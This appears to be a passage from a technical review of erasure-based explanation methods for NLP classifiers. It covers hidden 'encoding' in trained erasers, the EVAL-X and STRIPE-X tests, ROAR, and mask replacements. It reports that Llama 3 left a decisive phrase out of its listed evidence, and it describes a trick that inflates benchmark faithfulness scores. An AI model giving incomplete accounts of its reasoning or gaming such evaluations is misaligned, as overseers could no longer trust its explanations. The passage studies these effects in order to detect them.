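Encoding can also occur when every selected feature is relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. A blood test for troponin shows whether the heart is injured. If the result is abnormal, images of the heart are the most useful evidence, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An eraser can use the troponin result to choose which image to keep, then leave the result out. The predictor can infer the result from the kind of image it receives. A doctor who reads the explanation would conclude that troponin had no influence, although it determined which image mattered. Jethani and colleagues call troponin a control flow feature and prove that the best solution to the joint objective leaves such features out.

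To test this, they generated three datasets with eleven random numbers per example. The sign of the eleventh number determined which of the others affected the label. The table shows how often each method selected the eleventh number, which a correct explanation always includes.

| Dataset | L2X (%) | INVASE (%) | BASE-X (%) | REAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 24.3 | 41.1 | 35.0 | 100.0 |
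| second | 31.2 | 47.2 | 24.5 | 100.0 |
| third | 61.5 | 37.6 | 27.2 | 100.0 |

REAL-X is Jethani and colleagues' own method, and BASE-X is a version of it that trains the eraser and predictor together. In theory, the first three methods should never select the eleventh number. Jethani and colleagues attribute the higher figures to incomplete training and, for L2X, to a limit k large enough to include that number. On the first dataset, INVASE was right 71.3% of the time and REAL-X 70.1%, so the problem could not be detected from accuracy.

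### Training the predictor on random masks

REAL-X avoids a shared code by training the predictor on inputs with features hidden by coin flips, not on the eraser's selections. Random masks carry no information about the label, so the predictor can learn only from the visible values. The eraser then learns to choose features from which this predictor predicts well.

Jethani and colleagues use the same idea to check other methods. Their test, EVAL-X, trains a separate predictor on random masks and then gives it the selections of the eraser under examination. If the eraser's own predictor does much better than the EVAL-X predictor, the selections probably contain a code. On MNIST the results were:

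| Method | Accuracy of the method's own predictor (%) | Accuracy under EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's single pixel was almost useless to a predictor that hadn't learned the code. The most informative comparison is between BASE-X and REAL-X, because they train their erasers the same way but differ in how the predictor learns.

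The 11.4% figure may be somewhat too low. The EVAL-X predictor was trained with random masks that keep each of the 784 pixels with probability one half, and such masks practically never leave just one pixel. This doesn't threaten the conclusion, because one pixel can't distinguish ten digits anyway. It could matter more for text. In a text of 200 tokens, random masks keep about 100 tokens and almost never fewer than 70, so a selection of ten tokens would still be unlike the inputs used in training.

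None of Jethani and colleagues' experiments used text. Besides the random numbers and the digits, they tested chest X-rays. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 images, giving REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 and BASE-X, the next best, 2.29. These ranks measure how plausible the selections look to experts, so the EVAL-X scores are better evidence of whether the selections encode the answer.

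### A definition of encoding

For several years, researchers recognised encoding by example. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned it into a statistical property. An explanation is encoding if, for some selections that actually occur,

P(y | the selected values, and the fact that the method selected them) ≠ P(y | the selected values)

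Their main example has three bits, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c is 0, the label equals b with probability 0.9. The explanation method selects a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and it never selects c.

Suppose the explanation is "a = 1". Given only that value, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, which is the average of two equally likely cases. When c is 1, the probability is 0.9. When c is 0, the label depends on b instead of a, and the probability is 0.5. But the method selects a only when c is 1, so someone who knows how it works can conclude that the probability is 0.9. The difference between 0.7 and 0.9 comes entirely from the choice of bit.

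This can make the explanations confusing. When a is 1 and b is 0, changing c from 0 to 1 changes the likely label from 0 to 1. The explanation changes from "b = 0" to "a = 1", even though a and b stayed the same, and neither explanation mentions c.

The definition also covers encoding that is easy to mistake for a good explanation. Puli and colleagues give the example of the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." The relevant words are "not great", but "terrible" is more strongly associated with negative reviews. An eraser can infer the label from the whole sentence and then select "terrible" because it indicates that label more clearly. Readers would probably find this selection plausible, even though the word describes the day.

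Some harmless explanations also meet the definition. Suppose that in an invented collection of two-word reviews, "superb" appears equally often with the neutral word "film" and with "dull". The label is positive 98% of the time for "superb film" and 50% of the time for "superb dull", so "superb" by itself gives a 74% probability of a positive label. An eraser that highlights every opinion word will highlight "superb" alone only when the other word is neutral, so seeing it highlighted alone raises that probability to 98%. Strictly speaking this is encoding, but it wouldn't mislead a reader who knew that the eraser highlights every opinion word. So how much a selection encodes and what it hides matter more than whether it encodes at all.

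### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues say that a test of explanations weakly detects encoding if no encoding explanation can get the best possible score. It strongly detects encoding if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one.

They proved that EVAL-X meets only the weak standard. In their version, the score is the average logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to the correct label, so scores closer to zero are better. For the three bits, the scores are:

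| What the explanation selects | Encoding? | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a and b it points to | no | −0.33 |
| whichever of a and b c points to | yes | −0.44 |
| always a | no | −0.61 |
| always c | no | −0.69 |

The best explanation is honest, but it needs two bits. If the user allows only one, the highest score goes to the encoding explanation.

This is a problem for REAL-X, which optimizes nearly the same quantity. Puli and colleagues ran it on similar data with five bits and allowed it to select one. On at least 80% of the inputs, it selected the bit that the control bit pointed to, not the control bit itself. They also made composite images from a colored patch and two photographs of cats or dogs, where the color determined which photograph supplied the label. When REAL-X could select only one part of each image, it left out the color every time. In Jethani and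 colleagues' own experiments, REAL-X had always selected the control flow feature, but there it could select any number of features, subject to a penalty. Random masks prevent arbitrary codes such as L2X's single pixel, but they don't stop an eraser from leaving out a control flow feature when it can keep only a few features.

Accuracy is an even weaker test than the average logarithm. In the three-bit example, guessing that the label equals the selected bit is right 90% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible even with all three bits. In simulations by Puli and colleagues, several encoding explanations also tied with the best possible explanation on accuracy.

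Tests that remove the selected features fail here too. When c is 1 and the method removes a, the remaining bits b and c give no information about the label, so the selection looks complete. Puli and colleagues proved this for ROAR, which trains a new predictor on inputs without the selected features. The same reasoning applies to Yu and colleagues' complement predictor, although they don't discuss this case. Their predictor would do no better than chance on b and c, so the eraser would get no extra penalty for leaving c out of the selection. Their remedy can stop the eraser from selecting a comma in place of the evidence, but it can't make the eraser show how it chose between two pieces of evidence.

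### STRIPE-X

Puli and colleagues propose a stricter score called STRIPE-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × encoding measure

The encoding measure is the mutual information between the label and the choice of features, given the values of those features. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and here it is zero only if the explanation doesn't encode. The constant α, which Puli and colleagues set to 20, controls the size of the penalty.

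In the three-bit example, the encoding explanation has a measure of about 0.10, so its STRIPE-X score is about −0.44 − 2.04 = −2.48. The three non-encoding explanations have no penalty and keep the scores in the table. Puli and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, an encoding explanation scores lower than a non-encoding one. They also proved that a non-encoding explanation can't score below a known limit, which is −0.69 for two equally common labels, so any lower score is a sign of encoding.

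This guarantee assumes exact probabilities, but in practice trained networks estimate both parts of the score. Multiplying the penalty by 20 also magnifies their errors, so a non-encoding explanation can score badly if the networks overestimate its encoding. On the composite images, STRIPE-X correctly separated encoding from non-encoding explanations. The encoding explanations scored between −5.95 and −0.87, and an explanation that always showed the same photograph scored −0.61.

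### Explanations written by a language model

Puli and colleagues then examined explanations from the language model Llama 3. They generated 10,000 short reviews in which one adjective described the writer's day and another described a film. Each review ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The ending acts like the bit c because it determines which adjective applies to the film. They asked Llama 3 to identify the sentiment about the film and list the words it had used to do so.

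In one review, the day was "resplendent" and the film "hollow". Llama 3 listed only "hollow" when the review had the plain ending and only "resplendent" when it had the reversed ending. In more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the ending that determined which adjective applied. The explanations had an EVAL-X score of −0.497 and an encoding measure of 0.114, giving a STRIPE-X score of −2.78. An encoding measure of 0.01 would have been enough to lower the score to the limit of −0.69, so a small estimation error can't explain the result.

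The prompt may have contributed to the omission, because it asked for all the words that Llama 3 had looked at but also for as few words as possible. The reviews were also artificial, each with a single phrase that reversed its meaning. The experiment shows that a language model can leave out a decisive phrase when listing its evidence, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens with ordinary reviews.

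### Better scores for the same explanations

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues inflated ERASER scores with a method that also depends on detecting missing words. The method doesn't change the classifier's predictions on whole texts or the explanations of those predictions. They trained a second network to classify each input as a whole text, the selected tokens alone, or a text without its selected tokens. The network is usually right, since only whole texts read like normal writing.

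For a whole text, their program returns the original classifier's output. It reports complete confidence in the label when it detects selected tokens alone, and none when it detects a text with those tokens removed. On film reviews, this trick raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89. Even a random ranking of tokens scored 0.65 with the trick, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it.

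Hsia and colleagues also found two ways to get good results from EVAL-X on text. The first takes the classifier's predicted label and selects the words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data, without trying to find out which words the classifier used. With ten words per review, the EVAL-X predictor was 83.7% accurate, compared with 92.5% for the classifier. Hsia and colleagues count a drop of more than ten percentage points as detection, so on average this selection was not detected. The accuracy varied by about five points between training runs, so it may have been detected in some of them. With 100 words per review, the predictor was 92.4% accurate.

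Hsia and colleagues count any explanation built only from the predicted label as encoding, and they conclude from this result that EVAL-X misses it. Another reading is possible, because a word typical of positive reviews is real evidence that a review is positive, and a test of whether the words support the label should give it some credit. The score can't show that the classifier relied on those words, because EVAL-X doesn't test that directly.

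The second way, which is harder to defend, is to use access to the EVAL-X predictor to search each review for a single token that makes it give the desired label, even if the token means nothing to a reader. When Hsia and colleagues had no access, they trained their own copies of the predictor and selected tokens by majority vote, which passed the test once they used 50 tokens. Training a predictor on random masks therefore keeps it from learning a shared code with the eraser, but an eraser can still find inputs that happen to produce the desired label.

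### Correlations created by the selection

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe how a code can start. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and full stops are equally common in both. Early in training, the eraser might happen to keep a full stop from 60% of the positive reviews and 40% of the negative ones. Of the selections containing a full stop, 60% are then positive, although full stops and labels are unrelated in the original dataset. The predictor learns this pattern, which rewards the eraser for strengthening it. Cleaning the dataset beforehand wouldn't help, because the selection itself creates the correlation.

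Liu and colleagues trained an eraser on beer reviews with no reward for accurate predictions, so it selected about 10% of each text roughly at random. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training texts. A predictor trained on full texts was only about 58% accurate on the same selections, which suggests they contained little real evidence about the beer's aroma.

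However, the first predictor did much worse on new reviews. Memorising the training texts would explain this, even if there were no pattern in the eraser's choices. An eraser that ignores the label can't link full stops to positive reviews, except by chance in a limited sample. The experiment therefore shows that a predictor will readily learn from meaningless fragments, which is a necessary first step in Liu and colleagues' account, but it doesn't show the later steps.

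Their remedy adds an attacker, a second network that selects tokens to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can find a full stop in almost any negative review. The predictor then trains to give both labels equal probability for whatever the attacker selects. Real praise is harder to use in an attack because many negative reviews contain none. Even when the attacker finds some, the predictor should still be able to recognise praise. If praise were as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, half of the training on it would push the probability of "positive" towards 1 and half towards 0.5, for an average of 0.75.

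The remedy reduced the attacker's success rate on Lei and colleagues' system from very high to about 50%, no better than guessing. The selections also agreed better with human highlights in all nine comparisons on beer reviews. The largest improvement was for appearance with about 10% of the words selected, where the F1 score rose from 48.8 to 57.8.

The attack rate is more relevant than agreement with human highlights, which measures plausibility, although the predictor had trained against the same kind of attack. Each text experiment used only one random starting point. A remedy was still needed with a larger pretrained network. When Liu and colleagues used BERT in a system whose eraser and predictor share an encoder, the F1 score for appearance was 26.4, and adding the attacker raised it to 33.6. They also note that earlier remedies for degeneration sometimes fail.

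### Which designs are exposed

The risk depends on what the predictor can learn from the eraser, and on how much the eraser knows about the answer.

| Predictor | Examples | Can it learn a new code? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained with the eraser | Lei and colleagues, L2X, INVASE | yes | arbitrary codes and hidden control flow features |
| trained on random masks | REAL-X | no | hidden control flow features in short selections, tokens that happen to trigger a label |
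| frozen original model | Li and colleagues, Differentiable Masking | no | the same, and unpredictable responses to unfamiliar inputs |

Predictors trained together with the eraser are the most vulnerable to this problem because they can learn to give any selection whatever meaning helps them predict. A word that never reaches the predictor can still change the prediction by changing which other words the eraser keeps. When this happens, the selection is not a complete list of the words that influenced the prediction.

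Freezing a model stops it from learning a code, but doesn't prevent encoding as Puli and colleagues define it, because their definition concerns how the selection relates to the label. If the frozen model already responds more strongly to "terrible" than to "not great", an eraser whose selection depends on the answer can keep "terrible" without the two networks having learned a shared code.

Neither Jethani and colleagues nor Puli and colleagues tested Differentiable Masking, so we can only infer from its design how exposed it is to this problem. When its eraser reads word vectors, it can't determine the answer to a question, because each token's vector is separate from the others. When it reads upper layers whose hidden states reflect the answer, it could select tokens because they lead the frozen model back to that answer, even if the model originally reached it another way.

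In the Broncos question, the word "Broncos" has the same role as the bit c, because it determines whether Stanford or San Jose State is correct. An eraser with access to the answer could drop "Broncos" and keep only "Stanford University", as the exact search did. Differentiable Masking did not go that far in De Cao and colleagues' published example. But they also found that BERT could do without almost all of the tokens when the eraser read higher layers. BERT may no longer need those tokens, or the eraser may have enough information to keep only the ones that reproduce the answer.

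The learned baseline could also let the choice of tokens give away the answer, even when all texts share the same baseline. With two labels, training could find a baseline that makes the model predict "positive" when every token is erased. Positive texts would then need no tokens, and an empty selection would mean "positive". Nothing this extreme seems to have happened on film reviews, where the eraser kept more than half of the tokens, but a milder version would be hard to notice.

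A direct test would be to train two new predictors to reproduce BERT's outputs, one from the eraser's selections and the other from randomly masked inputs. If the first did much better when both were tested on the eraser's selections, the choice of tokens would be carrying information that the tokens themselves don't. Repeating this for erasers that read different layers would show whether the extra information grows towards the top of the network, as it should if the eraser gets the answer from the upper hidden states.

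## What to put in place of an erased token (2018 to 2026)

A classifier's confidence may fall after an erasure because it has lost evidence, or because it is responding unpredictably to a kind of text that was absent from its training data. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that was 97.9% confident that "It's also, clearly, great fun." is positive. Its confidence fell to 89.0% when the second comma was replaced with a padding token, which normally just fills out short texts, but only to 97.7% when the comma was replaced with the word "a". The padding token makes the comma look important, although a comma is unlikely to be evidence that a review is positive.

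### Erasing and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large an effect the second cause can have. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average color. The accuracy of a classifier trained on whole photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the damaged photographs, but the first classifier couldn't use it.

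Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It tests a method of ranking features in four steps:

1. Rank the features of every training and test example, using the original model.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of features with a neutral value in both sets, and make further copies with larger shares replaced.
3. Train new models from scratch on each altered training set and measure their accuracy on the matching test set.
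4. Compare the result with replacing the same share of features at random.

Removing the features that a good ranking puts first should lower accuracy more than removing random ones. Hooker and colleagues tested removal with and without retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell even though the features removed first were uninformative. When the model was retrained, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. On photographs, several popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than random rankings.

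ROAR measures the accuracy of new models, not of the one that produced the ranking. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the original model very likely found the removed features informative too. However, a model can rely on a feature even if accuracy doesn't fall after retraining without it. Li and colleagues' networks relied heavily on dimension 31 of the GloVe vectors, yet networks trained without it were about as accurate. A ranking that correctly put that dimension first would get no credit for it under ROAR. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another problem, a persistent bias in favor of blurry importance maps.

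### Recomputing the ranking for text

Text is often redundant. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a ranking puts "great" first and ROAR masks it, a retrained model can still classify the review as positive from "liked". Accuracy then stays high, so the ranking looks useless even though it is correct.

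Their version, Recursive ROAR, masks the top 10% of tokens, retrains the model, ranks the remaining tokens again with the new model, and repeats. Once "great" is masked, the new model should depend on "liked", so a faithful method should rank "liked" near the top. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, where the four informative features duplicate each other, the recursive version produced the same curve as the correct ranking, while plain ROAR did worse.

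To summarise a curve, Madsen and colleagues measure the area between it and the curve for random masking. They express this as a percentage of the area for an ideal ranking, which would immediately reduce performance to its level with every token masked. A negative score means the method did worse than random masking. The table compares plain gradients with integrated gradients on film reviews (IMDB), sentence pairs (SNLI) and an artificial reading task (bAbI-3). Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients.

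| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Integrated, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

The last figure is very uncertain, but the change on SNLI is well outside the margin of error. Madsen and colleagues conclude that a method's faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so a good result in one setting doesn't justify trusting the method in another.

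Retraining also shares a problem with trained erasers. The rankings explain the correct label, so "bad" tends to be masked in negative reviews and left visible in positive ones. A retrained model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. A high score is therefore more informative than a low one. Even a high score describes what to expect from a type of model on a task, not whether the explanations of one particular trained model are faithful.

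### A prediction that the training data never shaped

Hase and colleagues agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem, but they think Hooker and colleagues' argument is too weak when applied to a single trained model. In that case, there is no doubt that replacing the tokens caused any fall in the model's confidence. Asking what would have happened if the altered text had been familiar means asking about a different model, one with different training.

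Their own argument is that readers expect a word's score to reflect what the model learned about that word from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then explains its predictions by replacing each word with the mask token. Every explanation depends on the model's output for a lone mask, which never appeared in the training data. Design choices and chance, including the random seed used in training, largely determine that output.

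As an invented example, two copies of the classifier differ only in their seeds. Both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but when the mask replaces the word, one gives 0.90 and the other 0.20. The leave-one-out score of "superb" is therefore 0.05 in the first copy and 0.75 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from what people expect.

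People use one particular copy of a model, so its accidental habits are part of the behavior they need to understand. If masking "superb" lowers that copy's confidence by 0.75, the measurement is valid for that copy, and it could matter to someone whose texts sometimes arrive with words missing. But it doesn't show that the model treats "superb" as strong evidence, which is the usual interpretation. The accident in this example is in the model's response to the mask, and it is counted in the score for "superb". A researcher who can't retrain the model can at least repeat the test with several replacements. If the ranking of words changes a lot, the replacements are probably contributing to it.

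The risk of disturbing the model grows with the amount of text erased. Pham, Bui and colleagues found in *Double Trouble* that deleting one token lowered the accuracy of BERT classifiers by 3.5 percentage points on film reviews, 4.9 on sentence pairs and 1.1 on long reading passages. Deleting about half the tokens at a time, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Some of each drop must come from lost evidence, but leave-one-out clearly disturbs a model much less than sufficiency tests that keep only a few words.

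### Five replacements compared

Hase and colleagues compared five ways to erase a token from a transformer's input:

- **Deletion:** cut the token out, which shortens the text.
- **Mask token:** put the model's special mask token in its place.
- **Zero vector:** set the token's word vector to zeros.
- **Attention mask:** stop the other tokens from reading the erased token's hidden states, while every remaining token keeps its original position.
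- **Sampled words:** fill the gap with words from a language model and combine the resulting predictions.

They trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on film-review sentences, with ten seeds for each combination, and erased a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. Every replacement hid the same share of the text, so they took higher accuracy as a sign that the altered text was less unfamiliar to the model. The attention mask and the mask token did best. The better of the two beat the third-best replacement by up to 1.6 points with BERT on SNLI and up to 5.5 with RoBERTa. Zero vectors, which had worked well for Poerner and colleagues in recurrent networks, were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token with BERT on film reviews.

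Sampled words were often more than ten points behind the best replacement, but the comparison was unfair to them. According to the paper's supplement, the other four replacements were tested on ten random erasures of each text, with a majority vote over the predictions, while sampling was so slow that it was tested on only one. Each erasure leaves different words visible, so a vote over ten can draw on much more of the text. Sampled words may still be worse, because a wrong guess can add false evidence, but this comparison isn't a reliable measure of how much worse.

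### Plausible words from a language model

If masks and gaps are unfamiliar, ordinary words seem a natural alternative. Kim and colleagues call their method input marginalization. BERT estimates how likely each word w is to fill the gap at position i, and the method averages the classifier's predictions using these probabilities as weights:

f(y|x without token i) = sum over w of P(w | the other tokens) × f(y|x with w at position i)

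The token's score is the difference between the log odds of the label before and after erasure, where the odds are p / (1 − p) and p is the label's probability. An exact average would require running the classifier 30,522 times per token, once for each item in BERT's vocabulary. Ignoring items with a probability below 0.00001 reduced this to 791 runs on average and left the scores almost unchanged.

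This kind of score compares a word with its likely alternatives. In a negative review containing "bit" and "disappointing", "bit" counted against the negative label because stronger words such as "very" could have replaced it. Neutral words had an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when Kim and colleagues replaced erased words with zeros. The scores depend on the language model that supplies the alternatives. After Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one sentence fell from 0.256 to 0.007, although the classifier did not change.

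Pham and colleagues, who credit Harbecke and Alt with proposing the same idea in 2020, found a more serious weakness. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when that word is hidden. The average can therefore differ from the original prediction by no more than 0.0003, however much the classifier depends on the word. When Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer three times, the scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero each time.

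Such cases are common, since BERT correctly guessed the missing word about 49% to 65% of the time across three datasets. A score near zero could reasonably indicate that "hot" adds little information beyond "air balloons". But it is poor evidence about whether the classifier uses "hot", because a classifier that read only "hot" would produce the same score.

Kim and colleagues reported that input marginalization was more accurate than replacing words with zeros or with the token for unknown words. Their test replaced the top-ranked words with BERT's suggestions and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. Pham and colleagues reproduced this result on film reviews, then repeated the test but deleted the words instead of replacing them. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

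| Method that ranked the words | Test deletes words | Test replaces words using BERT |
|---|---|---|
| input marginalization | 0.473 | 0.492 |
| zeros | 0.437 | 0.497 |
| unknown-word token | 0.446 | 0.505 |
| deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 |

Each test favored the method that erased words the same way the test did, and the two tests gave nearly opposite rankings. Under ROAR, input marginalization was never significantly better than deletion. Retrained models were 74.6% accurate after losing the top 10% of words chosen by deletion and 76.2% accurate after losing those chosen by input marginalization, a small but significant advantage for deletion.

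Filling gaps with plausible words helped more when many words were missing. Pham and colleagues modified LIME so that BERT filled all the gaps in each sample, and the resulting rankings consistently scored slightly better on ROAR than those from ordinary LIME. This would make sense if unfamiliar text is a problem mainly when many words are erased.

Another approach is to choose replacement words because they change the classifier's answer. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, trained an editing model to rewrite the parts of a text that most affect a classifier's prediction, with the aim of producing a specified different label. On film reviews, the edits changed the label every time while altering about 17% of the words, and the results were about as natural as the originals, as measured by a language model. Such an edit shows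 one change that is enough to change the answer. It doesn't show how much each original word contributed, and the new words can carry strong evidence of their own.

### Models trained to accept erased text

Researchers can train a model to handle a replacement instead of looking for one that an existing model can handle. In Counterfactual Training, Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every text in a training batch, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. EVAL-X also learns from random masks, but in Counterfactual Training the model that learns from them is the one that performs the task.

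Accuracy on erased texts, tested only with BERT on SNLI, rose by up to 22.9 percentage points, and the differences between replacements almost disappeared. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The largest drop was from 58.8% to 57.4% on clinical-trial reports, while accuracy on one dataset rose very slightly.

After Counterfactual Training, however, sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores often became worse. On SNLI, a random search could usually find a fragment that left an ordinary model slightly more confident than the full text did, with an average sufficiency of −1.5 percentage points. After Counterfactual Training, the best fragments lowered the model's confidence by 15.4 points. On BoolQ, comprehensiveness under the same search fell from 55.8 to 31.6. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar text can more easily push a model's confidence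 close to 0 or 1, so some of the ordinary model's good scores reflected erratic responses to fragments.

This is probably only part of the reason. Training on erased copies also teaches a model to predict the right label from whatever text remains, so removing a few important words should affect its predictions less. The two models use text somewhat differently, so a lower score for the second doesn't mean its explanations are less faithful.

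Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to any amount of erasure. In each batch, they left half the texts unmasked and masked a random share of the tokens in the other half, from none to all. They trained RoBERTa this way on 16 datasets and found no loss of accuracy on unmasked texts. However, training took up to about twice as many passes through the data and was sometimes unstable on two artificial tasks.

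They then checked whether masked texts had become familiar to the new models. When they masked every token, ordinary models did worse than always guessing the most common label, while the new models matched that baseline. They also ran a statistical test comparing the hidden states from masked test texts with those from validation texts prepared in the same way as the training data. The new models passed consistently, except on a few datasets with every token masked. Passing doesn't prove that an input is familiar, because such a test can only detect unfamiliar inputs.

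On film-review sentences, the area between the random curve and the method's curve was 51.6 for leave-one-out, 31.8 for integrated gradients and 12.2 for plain gradients. But on an artificial reading task, leave-one-out and integrated gradients tied at about 40. Madsen and colleagues believe that their training makes erasure-based explanations more faithful, but they didn't measure these scores without that training because they consider such scores invalid. Leave-one-out also has an advantage here because the test, like the method, masks tokens.

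Mask tokens aren't always neutral, even for models trained with them. Diffusion language models generate text by gradually filling in a row of mask tokens, so their training uses masks throughout. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) gave these models multiple-choice questions with one-token answers and added extra masks after the place for the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 23 percentage points for the base version of LLaDA and up to 27 for the instruction-tuned version. Adding dots instead lowered accuracy by at most 3 and 10 points respectively, so most of the drop isn't due to the length of the added text.

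Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the base model was rarely trained on a long stretch of clean text followed by a block of masks, so the arrangement would be unfamiliar even though the mask token is not. But they note that the instruction-tuned model should have been trained on such arrangements often. They largely fixed the problem by training LLaDA to give the same answer with different numbers of masks. They added masks to the end of a prompt rather than substituting them for erased words, so the size of the effect may not carry over to explanations. Still, the result suggests that researchers should test the specific pattern of masks that an explanation uses.

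Most people who need an explanation can't retrain the model. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses a compromise from earlier work by Zhao and Aletras, which is to erase tokens partially. When testing sufficiency, this method keeps each number in a token's vector with a probability equal to the token's importance, and sets the others to zero. No token is removed just because its importance falls below a cutoff, but a vector with some numbers randomly set to zero may also be unlike any the model was trained on.

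### Searching for the best score

Once a score defines a good explanation, researchers can search for the selection of tokens that scores best. Hase and colleagues' Parallel Local Search runs ten searches at once. Each starts from a random selection of the permitted size, proposes a new one by swapping kept tokens for erased ones, and moves to it only if the score improves. No search scores a selection that another has already tried.

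They compared it with seven other methods on BERT models, usually allowing 1,000 forward or backward passes per explanation. For datasets with a question and a passage, they erased words only from the passage. The table shows scores, in percentage points, for three of the methods on models that had undergone Counterfactual Training. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

| Dataset | Sufficiency: LIME | Random search | Parallel Local Search | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Random search | Parallel Local Search |
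|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 27.1 | 15.4 | 14.2 | 75.3 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ | −1.6 | −2.5 | −3.5 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference | −14.9 | −12.7 | −20.3 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 38.7 |
| FEVER | 0.4 | −1.2 | −3.7 | 22.1 | 18.8 | 24.1 |
| MultiRC | −5.9 | −6.0 | −9.8 | 28.6 | 22.2 | 27.0 |

Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search. On film-review sentences short enough to test every selection, it came within 0.01 points of the best possible score, but random search also came within 0.3. LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons across ordinary and retrained models. This result reflects the design of the comparison as much as the quality of LIME, because random search uses its whole budget to try selections and keeps the best one, while LIME uses nearly all of its budget to estimate each word's influence.

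Hase and colleagues left trained erasers out of the comparison because, they report in a footnote, one did far worse than the other token-ranking methods in early experiments. They give no figures, but suggest that it may be hard to learn one rule that produces good explanations for every text. The finding is evidence against trained erasers as a way to get high scores, but it doesn't address De Cao and colleagues' objection that a perfect search can still give a misleading explanation.

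In the sequence 8 3 8 1 8 5 from the digit-counting test, a single 8 has a perfect sufficiency score. Removing more of the 8s would raise the comprehensiveness score, but selecting the 1 would improve neither score. Removing the 1 only makes the answer clearer, even though the network had to count it too.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, asked why anyone who trusts these scores would use a method that doesn't optimise them. They pointed out that leave-one-out is automatically the best possible method on a test that removes each word separately and checks whether the effects match the ranking. For tests that remove several words together, they used beam search to find the word order with the highest comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. On film-review sentences, beam search scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, and took slightly less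 time. The fastest version, which kept only one candidate at each step, scored 0.697 in less than a tenth of LIME's time.

The risk is that the search finds quirks of the score or of the model. To check this, Zhou and Shah tried four other scores. Their method needed to delete the fewest words to change a label, 25.2% on average against 28.1% for LIME, but it didn't lead on the other three. They also shuffled its rankings slightly, since an explanation that depended on a few unusual combinations of words should quickly get much worse. Their method got worse a little faster than the others but stayed ahead on the main scores. They conclude that overfitting is slight at most. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all of these scores measure how predictions change when words are deleted, and the deletions may produce unfamiliar text every time. Hsia and colleagues' inflated scores in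 *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* show how much a model's response to such text can matter.

A more independent test compares explanations with a correct answer that the explanation method has no access to. Zhou and Shah gave film-review sentences random labels, so that the original words didn't help predict them, and then planted clues to the new labels. Some clues were an added word or sentence, such as "A total waste of time." for one label, and others were systematic changes to small words such as "a" and "the". A model trained on these texts can predict the labels well only by using the clues. The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top, where 1 is perfect.

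| Planted clue | Beam search | LIME | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| added word, both labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| added sentence, both labels | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
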